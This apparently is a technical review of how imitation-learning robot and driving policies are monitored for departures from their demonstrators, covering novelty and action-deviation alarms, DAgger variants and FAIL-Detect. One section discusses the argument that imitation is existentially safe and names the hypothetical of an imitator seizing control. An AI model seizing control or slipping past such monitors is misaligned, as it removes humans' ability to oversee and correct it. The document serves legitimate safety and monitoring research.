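# Detecting when an imitator departs from its demonstrators: unfamiliar situations versus uncharacteristic actions

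## What an imitator is and two ways to tell that it has gone wrong

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from recordings of a demonstrator that already does it. The demonstrator is often a person driving a car or guiding a robot arm by remote control, and sometimes an existing program. Each recording pairs an observation (a camera image, the angles of a robot's joints, the text so far) with the action the demonstrator took in response. Training on these recordings produces an imitator, or policy, which takes an observation as input and returns an action. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) states the aim as approximating the expert's own policy, meaning the rule, possibly a partly random one, that leads from situations to actions. A driving imitator, for example, is trained to match what the drivers did, so no one has to define good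 driving.

The simplest method is behavioral cloning, which treats imitation as ordinary prediction. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) describes its two usual forms. When the actions come from a fixed list, like the moves in a board game, training raises the probability the network assigns to the demonstrator's move. When they are continuous, like a steering angle, the network typically outputs a single number, and training reduces the squared distance between that number and the demonstrator's. Cloning is crude, but according to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), large-scale robot control still relies mainly on it and related methods.

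### How small errors carry an imitator off course

When an imitator drives a car, a mistake affects the next image it receives, whereas a program that labels photographs can mislabel one without affecting the next. If the imitator steers slightly too far left, its next image shows the road from that position. The demonstrators mostly kept to the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain few such images. The network's output on them is therefore closer to a guess, and its next error will probably be larger. Researchers call this compounding error.

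*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) gives a worst-case bound on the imitator's extra cost. Suppose that the imitator errs with probability ε in situations drawn from the demonstrators' own runs, that the task lasts T steps, and that each step has a cost of at most 1. Then the imitator's total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most T²ε. T is squared because the first error can occur at any of T steps, and in the worst case the imitator never recovers from it, which adds a cost of up to T. If errors did not affect later situations, the expected number of errors would be Tε.

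For example, *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes an imitator that drives a simulated car and makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 in a minute. At one error per 10,000 decisions, Tε is 0.12 and T²ε is 144. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction problem with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. For these values it gives about 67, a little under half the T²ε bound.

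*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, with continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps if the imitator is a smooth, deterministic function of the current state, even in a physical system that damps disturbances when left alone. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. The paper also proves that plain cloning avoids this exponential growth when the demonstrations spread widely enough around the usual path.

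These are worst cases, and results in practice are mixed. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) nudged a single action in twelve simulated robot tasks, replayed the remaining actions unchanged and estimated how fast the resulting deviation grew or shrank over 24 steps. Depending on the task and the source of the states, the deviation clearly grew in 3 to 31 percent of states and clearly shrank in at most 5.5 percent. In most states, the change was too small or too noisy to classify. Letting the imitator choose a new action at every step often stopped the clear growth but seldom made the deviation shrink.

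By contrast, Kieto's imitator learned from about 3.3 hours of driving and then drove for hours without a collision. It was alone on the road, and the claim rests on the author's observation rather than logged measurements. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) attributes easy successes to networks that can represent the expert exactly, so that ε falls to zero with enough data. But more data does not always solve the problem. Park and Levine trained imitators on an endless stream of fresh demonstrations in two simulated tasks. Those that chose one action at a time still failed almost completely, while those that committed to 25 actions at once did far better. Compounding error is one possible explanation. Another is that human-like behavior depends on what came before, so a policy that uses only the present observation cannot reproduce it.

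As a remedy, Ross and colleagues proposed dataset aggregation (DAgger), which lets the imitator act, has the expert label the situations it reached, and retrains it on the enlarged data. This requires an available and patient expert, and it doesn't address what to do about an imitator that is already running.

### Two checks, and a question that neither answers

Write o for the observation and a for the action. Two quantities matter, and both concern the demonstrators:

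- p(o) is the probability of the observation under the demonstrators' recordings. An *input-novelty check* raises an alarm when p(o) is low, whatever the imitator then does.
- p(a|o) is the probability that a demonstrator who received o would take action a. An *action-deviation check* raises an alarm when p(a|o) is low for the action that the imitator has chosen.

Each number has to be estimated with a model fitted to the recordings. This report calls the model for p(a|o) the reference model. It has to be separate from the imitator, because an imitator can assign nearly all its probability to an action that no demonstrator would take. For continuous quantities, p is a density, which can exceed 1 and depends on the units, so only comparisons between values are meaningful.

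A situation can be familiar or not, and an action typical or not, which gives four cases.

| Situation | Action | Example | Alarm that should fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Typical | On a dry highway in steady traffic, the car keeps its lane and its distance | None |
| Familiar | Untypical | At an ordinary red light, the car accelerates | Action-deviation |
| Unfamiliar | Typical | The recordings come from a warm city; snow falls, and the car slows down as those drivers would | Input-novelty |
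| Unfamiliar | Untypical | An overturned truck blocks the road, a sight absent from the recordings, and the car keeps its speed | Both |

The snow is a case of benign novelty, because the alarm correctly flags an unfamiliar situation but the car was driving well. The truck is a harder case than the table suggests. The recordings don't show what a driver would do there, so the reference model has to extrapolate, and it may make the same mistake as the imitator. The action alarm can then miss the mistake, which is a reason to monitor inputs even if actions are the only concern. An alarm on inputs alone, however, will never catch the car at the red light.

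Departing from the demonstrators is different from failing the task. A car can do what the recorded drivers would have done and still skid on ice that none of them would have seen. It can also take a turn that no driver took and arrive early. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that some applications need the expert's precise path while others need only a similar result. Demonstrators also have faults. If the recorded drivers habitually roll through stop signs, an imitator that does the same passes both checks, and one that stops fully may set off the action alarm. Experimenters like to score alarms against task failure because failure is easy to record, but a good score is only indirect evidence that an alarm detects departures from the demonstrators.

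### A worked example: the obstacle in the road

An obstacle stands in the middle of the road. Half the drivers steer left of it, which we write as a = −1, and half steer right, a = +1. Driving straight on is a = 0. Within each group the steering varies with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the drivers' density is an even mixture of two bell curves:

p(a|o) = ½ N(a; −1, 0.2²) + ½ N(a; +1, 0.2²)

where N(a; μ, σ²) = exp(−(a − μ)² / 2σ²) / (σ√(2π)).

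At a = +1 the right-hand curve is at its peak, 1/(0.2 × 2.507) ≈ 1.995, and contributes half of that, 0.997, to the density. The left-hand curve is centered ten standard deviations away and adds almost nothing. At a = 0, five standard deviations from both centers, the two curves together give a density of 1.995 × e^(−12.5), or about 0.0000074. The density at a = +1 is roughly 134,000 times the density at a = 0, so their natural logarithms differ by about 11.8 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

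If an imitator trained by squared error outputs the number c, its average loss over the drivers is 1.04 + c². The loss is lowest, at 1.04, when it steers straight into the obstacle, compared with 2.04 when it steers cleanly to either side. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) gives the general rule that the minimizer is the mean of the demonstrated actions, which may not match any of them. The paper adds that a real network may instead settle on one side. Such a network would avoid the obstacle and lose only the drivers' variety.

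The input-novelty check would not detect the averaging imitator's error, because the recordings can contain thousands of such obstacles, which makes the situation familiar. Another popular method, a self-uncertainty score, would also fail. It involves training several copies of the imitator from different random starting points and raising an alarm when their outputs diverge. Here every copy converges on 0, so the uncertainty score is low even though the action is wrong, and more data would only bring the copies closer together. The error shows up only when the imitator's output is compared with the distribution of the drivers' own actions.

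Even that comparison can fail if the reference model is too simple. The single bell curve that best fits these drivers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.02. Its density is 0.39 at 0 and 0.24 at ±1, so the collision course would score as more typical than anything the drivers did. A reference model must be able to represent two peaks to assign a low density to the actions between them.

The effect appears on real roads in a milder form. In *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023), each type of model drove a car three times through three stretches of road where it might swerve toward a side road. The model that output a single steering value swerved toward the side road on 89 percent of passes, compared with 33 percent for one that output a mixture of bell curves. Nine passes per model is a small sample. The models that swerved less also did not need fewer interventions over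 the whole drive, probably because so little of the route offered a real choice.

### Why one combined score can hide the action

It is tempting to skip the distinction, fit one model to pairs of observation and action, and raise an alarm when the pair is improbable. By the product rule p(o,a) = p(o) p(a|o), and taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum:

−log p(o,a) = −log p(o) − log p(a|o)

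Both checks are in there, but they differ greatly in size. Each camera frame that Kieto's imitator receives is 96 by 96 pixels in three colors, or 27,648 numbers, while the action consists of three. A crude model treats every number in the image as an independent draw from a bell curve. Each number then contributes a variance of one half to −log p(o), so the total varies between ordinary images with a standard deviation of about 118 nats. The 11.8 nats that separate steering around the obstacle from steering into it are a tenth of that. Neighboring pixels are far from independent, but even if the image had only a hundredth as many independent parts, the ordinary variation would be about 12 nats, as large as the difference between the two actions.

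A combined score can also miss a strange action if an unusually plain image lowers the sum. Keeping the terms separate avoids this and shows an operator which kind of departure triggered the alarm. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrators' behavior from the imitator's. The discriminator may also score the observation and the action together.

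### Other causes of bad actions in familiar situations

Sampling, like averaging, can make an imitator act badly on a well-covered input. Some imitators output a distribution over actions and draw one at random, so they occasionally take a very unlikely action. At 1,200 decisions a minute, an action with a probability of one in 10,000 is drawn about every eight minutes. An action-deviation check suits this case well because it examines the action drawn.

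Underfitting is more systematic. Kieto's imitator was trained on 236,882 examples, about 25,000 of which show turns. Turns were therefore familiar to it, yet its squared error on right turns was nearly twice that on straight road. Park and Levine note that fitting data from humans often requires a much larger network than fitting data from scripted controllers, so a network that looked adequate in a synthetic test can be too small for the real recordings. A reference model can help here only if it fits the data better than the imitator does.

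The most awkward cause is a misleading cue, which predicts the demonstrators' actions in the recordings without being the reason for them. In most recorded moments when a car is standing still, it is still stationary a moment later. A network that receives the car's speed as input can therefore learn to stay stopped whenever the car is stopped, even at a green light. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) lists the lack of a causal model among the limits of driving imitators. Kieto discloses a different sort of possible cue. The simulator drew green route markers for debugging, and the camera recorded them, so a network could have learned to follow the markers instead of the road. A reference model trained on the same recordings can learn the same cue and therefore accept the resulting action.

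### Where to set the alarm

Each check produces a score and needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. The threshold is easy to choose in the obstacle example. Only 1 percent of the drivers have a −log p(a|o) above about 3.3, and driving straight on scores 11.8, so a threshold of 3.3 catches the error with few false alarms. In practice, the scores of normal and abnormal cases overlap, so raising the threshold reduces false alarms (alarms when nothing is wrong) but increases misses (problems that raise no alarm).

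A common way to calibrate the threshold uses only successful runs. For example, the imitator completes the task 50 times, with a score computed at every step, and the highest score from each run is kept. The threshold is set at the fifth-highest of these 50 maxima. If a new successful run is like the old ones, its maximum is equally likely to fall at any of the 51 places in the sorted order, so it exceeds the threshold with probability 5/51, a little under 10 percent. The calibration uses whole runs because even a 1 percent false-alarm rate per step would mean about a dozen false alarms a minute at 1,200 decisions a minute.

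The guarantee lapses when conditions change, for example when all 50 runs took place in dry weather and today it rains. It also uses success as a stand-in for characteristic behavior, so an odd action that happened to work raises the threshold for flagging later odd actions. And it puts no limit on misses, which can be measured only with examples of runs that went wrong. When such runs are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose that 10 runs in 1,000 go wrong, and that the alarm catches 8 of them but also goes off in 5 percent of the other 990. That gives about 50 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven is real, and an operator may well start ignoring the alarm.

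### Why AI safety researchers care

Interest in imitators comes partly from an argument that imitation is a comparatively safe way to build powerful AI. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who gained it would accept human extinction. An imitator that seized control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, easy to tell from a person, whereas an advanced imitator should imitate well. They contrast imitators with systems that plan over the long term and are trained to be competent rather than humanlike.

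One objection is that people may have refrained from total control only because they couldn't take it. Holding that much power is a situation with very low p(o), and no recording can establish what p(a|o) is there. The argument also has a more basic gap, since it assumes an accurate imitator. Cohen and Hutter may be right that a catastrophic departure would be easy to distinguish from human behavior, but someone still has to make the comparison before the action takes effect. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) consider the possibility that a single mistake leads to completely different events in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where the imitator can ask the demonstrator for help.

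## EnsembleDAgger: the learner's doubt against its distance from the expert

Roboticists had to choose between the two checks early, because DAgger, a popular training method, puts a half-trained imitator in control of the machine. The expert then labels the situations that the imitator (called the learner in this literature) reaches. Ross and colleagues proved that the best of the successive learners falls short of the expert by at most about uTε, instead of T²ε. Here T is the length of the task, u is the most that one wrong action can worsen the result if the expert takes over right after it, and ε is the error rate that a single learner could achieve on the situations reached so far. If the expert can recover quickly, u stays small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T.

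A half-trained learner can also wreck a robot, so DAgger lets the expert act part of the time. At each step a weighted coin flip determines who is in control, and the expert's share shrinks from round to round. The flip doesn't depend on what the learner is about to do. In *EnsembleDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018) replaced it with a rule that has two conditions, one on the learner's action and one on its uncertainty. They also tested each condition alone, which makes their experiment an early direct comparison between an action-deviation check and a stand-in for an input-novelty check.

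### The discrepancy rule

The condition on the action comes from SafeDAgger, which Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tested in a car-racing simulator. Write a for the learner's action and a* for the expert's. The learner may act only if

‖a − a*‖² ≤ τ

Zhang and Cho applied this to the steering angle, measured on a scale from −1 to 1. They set τ = 0.0025, so the two angles could differ by at most 0.05. After the first round of cloning, about 78 percent of their training examples passed.

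The rule needs the expert's action at every step, so a human expert has to keep driving in parallel, and letting the learner control the car saves no labor. Zhang and Cho therefore trained a second network to predict, from the learner's internal image features, whether the deviation would exceed τ. On unfamiliar tracks, this network gave control to their expert (a program that knew the positions of all the cars) 7 percent of the time without traffic and 11 percent with it. That was enough for a purely cloned learner to complete every lap. Zhang and Cho inferred from sample images that the network was reacting to other cars and sharp curves, which means it detected difficult situations but fell short of checking the particular action.

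### The doubt rule

Menda and colleagues compared against the ideal version of SafeDAgger, which sees the expert's real action. They called it the discrepancy rule and set beside it a doubt rule. The learner is now an ensemble of networks (ten in their first experiment), ā is the mean of the proposed actions and σ² is their variance:

- discrepancy rule: ‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ
- doubt rule: σ² ≤ χ

EnsembleDAgger lets the learner act only if both conditions hold.

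The doubt rule is meant to detect unfamiliar states by measuring how much the networks' actions disagree. Training makes the networks agree only where there is data, and elsewhere they extrapolate differently. Menda and colleagues checked this on a wavy curve with eight sample points. They compared the spread of ten networks' predictions with the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data, and judged by eye that the two were similar.

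Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe also assumes that a careful expert stays away from danger and so leaves few examples near it. Menda and colleagues concede that this assumption fails at bottlenecks, where the task regularly takes the expert close to danger. They would have preferred the tolerance for discrepancy to shrink smoothly as the learner's doubt grows, but used two fixed thresholds because these are easier to interpret.

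### Equal budgets on a pendulum

The first test was to stabilize a pendulum with limited torque. The state consists of two numbers, the angle and its rate of change, so one can map the states in which each rule lets the learner act. To compare the rules fairly, Menda and colleagues searched before each round for values of χ and τ that would let the learner act in the same fraction of a grid of states under both rules. They increased this fraction as training went on.

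Under the doubt rule, the permitted states clustered around those the expert had already labeled. The learner moved the pendulum to the edge of this familiar region, where the expert took over and supplied new labels. Under the discrepancy rule, the permitted states were scattered across the map, many of them far from any data, where the learner's output matched the expert's by chance. The learner could seldom leave the expert's usual paths, so it learned little more from the new data than it would have from plain cloning. Learners trained under the doubt rule could stabilize the pendulum alone from a much larger set of starting states.

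A learner that agrees with the expert by chance is still about to do nearly what the expert would do, so it is not an error to call its present action characteristic. But the agreement is a poor reason to trust the learner's next action, because nothing in the data supports the match.

Chance agreement is also unusually likely with the pendulum because its action is a single number. Plotted over the possible states, the learner's and the expert's actions form two surfaces, which typically cross along whole curves. A robot with six motors has to match the expert on all six numbers at once, which should happen by chance much less often.

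In a second version, Menda and colleagues fixed the thresholds in advance and repeated a six-round training run 30 times. Under the doubt rule with χ = 0.001, the pendulum never left the region from which the expert could recover it. Under the discrepancy rule with τ = 0.1 or 0.05, it sometimes did. The stricter value reduced these failures but also slowed learning. This time the discrepancy rule let the learner act in many times more states than the doubt rule did, which probably explains part of the difference in failures. The doubt rule also produced better learners, which the difference in states can't explain.

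### HalfCheetah

The larger test used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 18 numbers in its observation and six in its action. The ensemble had five networks, and training lasted seven rounds, each adding one run of up to 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried the doubt rule with χ at 0.02, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the discrepancy rule with τ at 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and the two together in matched pairs from (0.02, 0.2) to (0.5, 5). They repeated every setting 100 times and scored both the learner alone and the learner and expert sharing control. HalfCheetah has no defined failure state, so they treated a high score under shared control as a sign of safety.

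For the same loss in the shared score, doubt alone trained a better learner than discrepancy alone. Using both rules always raised the shared score above that of either rule alone, as expected, since the combined rule hands over to the expert more often. It improved the learner itself only slightly over doubt alone, and only at χ = 0.05 and τ = 0.5. Chance agreement should be rare with six-number actions, so doubt's advantage here probably comes more from where the learner collects new data than from catching such agreement.

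These results are about training, and neither experiment scored the rules as detectors of uncharacteristic actions. The discrepancy rule has an obvious advantage at that task because it uses the expert's action.

### Does low doubt imply low discrepancy?

Menda and colleagues argue that when the learner is confident, its actions will usually be close to the expert's, because the ensemble's networks agree only in states like those in the data. If so, the doubt rule catches most of the cases the discrepancy rule would catch, and it does not need a live expert.

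The obstacle in the road is a counterexample, because the members of an averaging ensemble agree on steering straight into it, so their action passes the doubt rule. The expert's swerve to either side is at a squared distance of about 1 from that action, so the discrepancy rule stops the car if τ is below 1.

However, the discrepancy rule has its own problem here. Suppose a better learner swerves left, as half the drivers do, while the expert on duty would have gone right. The squared distance is about 4, and any τ large enough to accept this ordinary swerve also accepts the collision course. The expert's action is a single draw from p(a|o), and when that distribution has two peaks, the distance to one draw is a poor measure of how probable the learner's action was.

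Menda and colleagues assume a "primarily unimodal" expert, one who mostly has a single preferred action in each situation, so their claim does not cover the obstacle. Even when only one action is right, networks that are all too small or have all picked up the same misleading cue will agree on a wrong one. The evidence for the argument is also indirect. Training went better with doubt alone than with discrepancy alone, but nobody counted how often confident networks were far from the expert. Menda and colleagues note that the doubt rule does not limit how far the learner may stray from the expert in a familiar state.

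The combined rule would catch such errors as long as an expert is present. It also saves some of the expert's time, because the expert's action affects the decision only when the networks agree. After training, when nobody supplies a*, only the doubt rule is left, and it misses confident errors.

### Diff-DAgger and demonstrations with several routes

More expressive networks fail in the opposite way. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) trained learners to travel around a circle from demonstrations that went both clockwise and counterclockwise. At the fork each network took one route, so the ensemble's variance was high even though the place was familiar.

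Their alternative uses a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into an action by removing the noise in small steps and can represent several routes at once. Diff-DAgger takes the action the robot has planned, adds fresh noise to it, and measures how badly the network predicts the correction. In most of the tests, the robot called the expert if this loss exceeded the 99th percentile of the training losses twice in a row. Lee and colleagues trained learners to succeed about half the time and compared the alarms with the outcomes of 100 runs per task:

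| Simulated task | Ensemble: failures caught | Ensemble: false alarms in successful runs | Diff-DAgger: failures caught | Diff-DAgger: false alarms in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 81% | 69% | 88% | 23% |
| Pushing, one expert | 100% | 89% | 83% | 8% |
| Pushing, two experts | 29% | 10% | 100% | 48% |
| Plugging in a charger | 22% | 73% | 68% | 18% |

With one pushing expert, the ensemble raised an alarm in almost every run, but it missed most failures when the demonstrations included a second expert who rotated the object the other way. Lee and colleagues suspect that the conflicting demonstrations raised the variance on the training data, and therefore the threshold. They also changed other settings between the two tests, so this may not be the whole reason.

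Diff-DAgger's signal is still a self-uncertainty score, because the learner's own model scores the learner's action. If a diffusion policy had learned that driving at the obstacle is normal, the loss there would be low.

### Newer signals for calling a human

Some successors measure novelty directly. Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*, object that ensembles do not distinguish missing data from a choice between valid actions. They score the current state by its distance to the K-th nearest expert-labeled state. The system requests labels only after a run ends, so it does not prevent accidents, but it reduces the expert's workload by up to 96 percent compared with DAgger.

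Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TimelyDAgger*, tested that distance as a predictor of failure and found it better than Diff-DAgger's loss in 12 of the 13 settings where they compared the two. They caused the failures by moving or replacing objects, which favors any novelty score. Their own system monitors the internal features of a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes in images and written instructions, and calls the expert when the features depart from those seen in the demonstrations. It then adjusts its threshold based on the expert's actions, so that the next call comes earlier if the expert begins by undoing the robot's last movement and later if the robot would have done the same as the expert. The timing matters a good deal. In one task, with equal amounts of expert data, the retrained robot succeeded 42 percent of the time after immediate takeovers and 78 percent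 after takeovers at step 80.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, instead predict the discrepancy. They train a score on both the observation and the proposed action, with a target of −1 for the expert's actions and +1 for learner actions that differ too much from them. In their driving example, ensemble variance did not trigger a request for help when the car ahead turned sharply, but did trigger one on a curve that the learner was handling well. After 2,000 steps of expert involvement, their learner completed 82 percent of test drives, against 60 percent for EnsembleDAgger. The expert was itself a trained network, with a success rate of 84 percent, so the method has not yet been tested with the inconsistent behavior of real drivers.

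Other systems compare neither observations nor actions with the demonstrations:

- Igbinedion (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, rewarded a separate network for successful navigation and penalized it for using human time. In an unfamiliar building, success rose from under 10 percent to 93 percent with a human in control 23 percent of the time, though that figure includes the human's own driving.
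- Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, separate uncertainty about what the user wants, which leads to a question, from an inability to do it, which leads to a request for intervention.
- Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, use a general model that estimates progress from video, and call a human when progress falls sharply or stalls. Over four real-robot tasks, average success rose from 49 to 64 percent in two rounds of retraining, compared with 55 percent for Diff-DAgger. The alarm comes only after something has gone wrong, and a robot that makes progress in a way no demonstrator would use never triggers it.

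The original pair of thresholds is still used, for instance in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (2026). *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) keeps the two-part structure but needs neither an ensemble nor a live expert for the comparison. It stores the images and actions of earlier successful runs. At each check, it retrieves the moments that look most like the present one and measures how far the robot's planned movement is from the closest actions recorded at those moments. At the obstacle, a left swerve would match the recorded left swerves, but driving straight on would match nothing. The robot keeps control only if the scene is familiar and the movement is close to a recorded one, so it also hands over control in unfamiliar scenes that it would have managed well.

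## FAIL-Detect: watching a robot's observations for unfamiliar situations

A working robot usually has no expert beside it to supply the right action, and nobody can list in advance every way it might fail. Its builders do have recordings of successful runs. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), most of them at the Toyota Research Institute, tried to build a failure alarm from such recordings alone. Because the demonstrations all succeed, the researchers treat failures as situations missing from the recordings. Harmless situations can also be missing, and they cause many of the system's false alarms.

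FAIL-Detect has two parts. One turns what the robot sees or plans to do into a single score, and the other sets an upper limit on that score for each point in the task. The imitators were diffusion policies and flow-matching policies. Both turn noise into actions, but flow-matching policies usually do it in fewer steps. Each policy plans a sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again.

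### What the nine scores read

Xu and colleagues compared nine scores. They devised logpZO themselves, adapted six others from different uses, and took STAC and PCA-kmeans from earlier work on monitoring robots:

| Input | Score | What a high score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | logpZO | A flow model maps the observation to unusually large noise |
| Observation | lopO | A flow model gives the observation a low density |
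| Observation | CFM | The flow model's path from the observation to noise is curved |
| Observation | NatPN | A Bayesian classifier has little evidence about observations like this one |
| Observation | PCA-kmeans | The observation is far from 64 typical ones |
| Both | Random network distillation (RND) | A trained network fails to copy a random one |
| Both | DER | A model that predicts actions from observations has little evidence |
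| Action | SPARC | The planned movement is jerky |
| Action | STAC | Successive plans disagree |

None of the nine properly checks for action deviation. SPARC and STAC use only the robot's own plans, and a plan can be smooth and consistent even if no demonstrator would follow it. DER comes closest because it fits a distribution of actions for each observation. But that distribution is a single bell curve, so in the example of the obstacle in the road, it would peak on the collision course.

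The observation consists of readings of the robot's own state, such as whether the gripper is open, and the features that the imitator's vision network extracts from the camera images. The alarm therefore can't use any visual information that the network discards. The observation contains 274 numbers in three of the simulated tasks and 6,732 in one of the real ones.

### Three of the scores, step by step

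The new score, logpZO, comes from a flow model trained to connect observations with random noise. Training takes an observation O from a demonstration and a list Z of equally many random numbers, each drawn from a standard bell curve. It then picks a point on the straight line between them,

O[s] = O + s(Z − O), with s between 0 and 1,

and teaches a network f to predict the direction Z − O from that point and s. Following these directions all the way from s = 0 to s = 1 turns the demonstrators' observations into standard noise. The density of such noise is proportional to exp(−‖Z‖²/2), so a large squared length means a low density. To save time, Xu and colleagues take a single step from the new observation and measure the length of the result:

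Ẑ = O + f(O, 0), score = ‖Ẑ‖²

The shortcut changes what the score means. At s = 0 the network receives only O, and if training matches observations with noise at random, O carries no information about Z. The best prediction of Z is then its average, zero, so a perfectly trained network would map every familiar observation to about zero. On this reading, logpZO is less a density than a measure of how far the network misses that target on observations unlike its training data.

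Random network distillation uses such an error explicitly. A second network is trained on the demonstrations to reproduce the outputs of a first network, whose random weights never change, and the score is the squared difference between their outputs. The second network should match the first only near the data it learned from. Since both networks take the observation and the planned actions together as input, the score could in principle rise when a familiar view comes with a strange plan. But the score combines the two, and in the towel-folding task the observation has 4,176 numbers and the plan only 320, so the plan may contribute little.

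PCA-kmeans needs no extra network. It compresses the features of the training observations to the few directions in which they vary most (principal component analysis), sorts them into 64 clusters and stores the center of each. A new observation's score is its distance to the nearest center. Changes in the directions dropped by the compression don't affect the score.

### A threshold that moves with the task

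Scores also rise and fall during successful runs, for instance when the gripper closes on an object. A single threshold has to clear the highest of these ordinary peaks, which leaves it too loose elsewhere. FAIL-Detect therefore calibrates a threshold for each step:

1. It splits a set of successful runs in two. The first group gives the mean score μₜ at each step t and a scale sₜ, which can be wider where successful runs vary more.
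2. For every run in the second group, it finds the largest value that (score − μₜ)/sₜ reaches at any step.
3. It picks the number h that only 5 percent of those maxima exceed. The threshold at step t is μₜ + h·sₜ.

This is conformal prediction applied to a whole curve. It guarantees that a successful run in unchanged conditions has at least a 95 percent probability of staying under the moving threshold from start to finish. As with the constant threshold in the 50-run example, the guarantee covers only such runs. A score made of random numbers would also meet it, but would catch only about 5 percent of failures.

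On real robots, there may be too few successful runs to achieve even the 5 percent. For one towel condition, Xu and colleagues had 13 successful runs for the second step. The strictest rule that 13 runs support is to set h at the largest of their maxima, and a new successful run has a 1 in 14 chance, or about 7 percent, of exceeding it.

STAC originally used a constant threshold, so it can be used to test what the moving one adds. In a task where successful runs last about 151 steps, switching to the moving threshold brought STAC's alarms forward from step 352 to step 119 on average and raised its weighted accuracy from 0.38 to 0.76. The switch helped in 13 of 16 comparisons, but in one of the others, weighted accuracy fell from 0.26 to 0.05.

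### Bumped cameras and real arms

The simulated tasks were placing a square nut on a rod, moving a can to a bin, handing a hammer from one arm to another, and assembling a frame with a tool on it. Xu and colleagues ran the flow-matching policy 1,000 times per task in normal conditions and another 2,000 times with a camera that jumped up by 10 centimeters mid-run, as if someone had knocked it. The jump lowered the policy's success rate from 85 to 63 percent with the hammer and from 98 to 84 percent with the can, so an alarm that went off at every jump would have been false most of the time.

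Two real robot arms did two further tasks, with at most 50 test runs per condition. In the first, the arms folded a red towel twice and pushed it to a corner of the table. In some runs, a person pulled the towel out of place after the first fold. In others, the towel started crumpled, with a blue spatula beside it. In the second task, the arms stood a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. Some runs used a green towel, although the recordings contained only white and gray ones.

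The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. Random guessing gets 50 percent. With the best score chosen separately for each condition, balanced accuracy averaged about 76 percent in simulation and 74 percent on the real arms. These figures are higher than a user should expect, because the best scores were chosen after the results were known, and someone who installs an alarm has to choose one score beforehand.

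Four tasks, two camera positions and two measures of accuracy give 16 simulated comparisons. logpZO was among the top three scores in 11 of them, random network distillation in 10, STAC in 9 and PCA-kmeans in 3. logpZO also came first most often, though the paper's text and a figure caption differ on whether this was nine or ten times. On the real arms, logpZO made the top three in 9 of 12 comparisons, random network distillation in 8 and PCA-kmeans in 7. The real-arm tests left out STAC because it was too slow. It samples 256 plans at every step, which took 1.45 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 seconds for logpZO.

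Many of the simulated failures happened with the camera in its usual place, so the starting situation was familiar. An observation score can still catch them because a mistake soon changes what the robot sees. For example, logpZO jumped when the nut slipped from the gripper and when the arms dropped the hammer. But such a score can catch a bad action only after the action has had an effect, and only if the effect looks unfamiliar. A car that runs a red light next sees the middle of an intersection, which it has seen many times before, so the score could miss the mistake. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, and made little use of the images.

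### False alarms on crumpled and green towels

In simulation, thresholds from normal runs also worked well after the camera jump, but they worked poorly on the real arms. When Xu and colleagues calibrated on normal runs and then presented the crumpled towel or the green one, most scores flagged far too many runs, in some cases nearly all of them. The robot successfully folded the crumpled towel in 58 percent of 50 runs, so an alarm that went off in every run would be wrong 29 times. With the green towel, it succeeded in 52 percent of runs under the diffusion policy and 76 percent under the flow-matching policy.

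Xu and colleagues reply that the successful runs in these conditions were often slow and jerky, and could fairly be counted as failures. Counting a jerky fold as a failure is reasonable, but doing so here changes the definition of failure after the results are known. As warnings of an unfamiliar situation, most of these alarms were correct. The green towel was new to the robot. It is less clear whether the crumpled towel was, because Xu and colleagues say in one place that crumpled towels made up less than about 15 percent of the data and in another that there were none.

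Recalibrating on successful runs from the new condition made the alarms more usable. But someone must know about the green towel beforehand and collect successful runs with it, so recalibration helps only with planned changes.

Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026), in *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning via Statistical and Semantic Filtering*, address the same false alarms differently. Their system, FIDeL, first checks for anything unusual and then uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to determine whether it matters.

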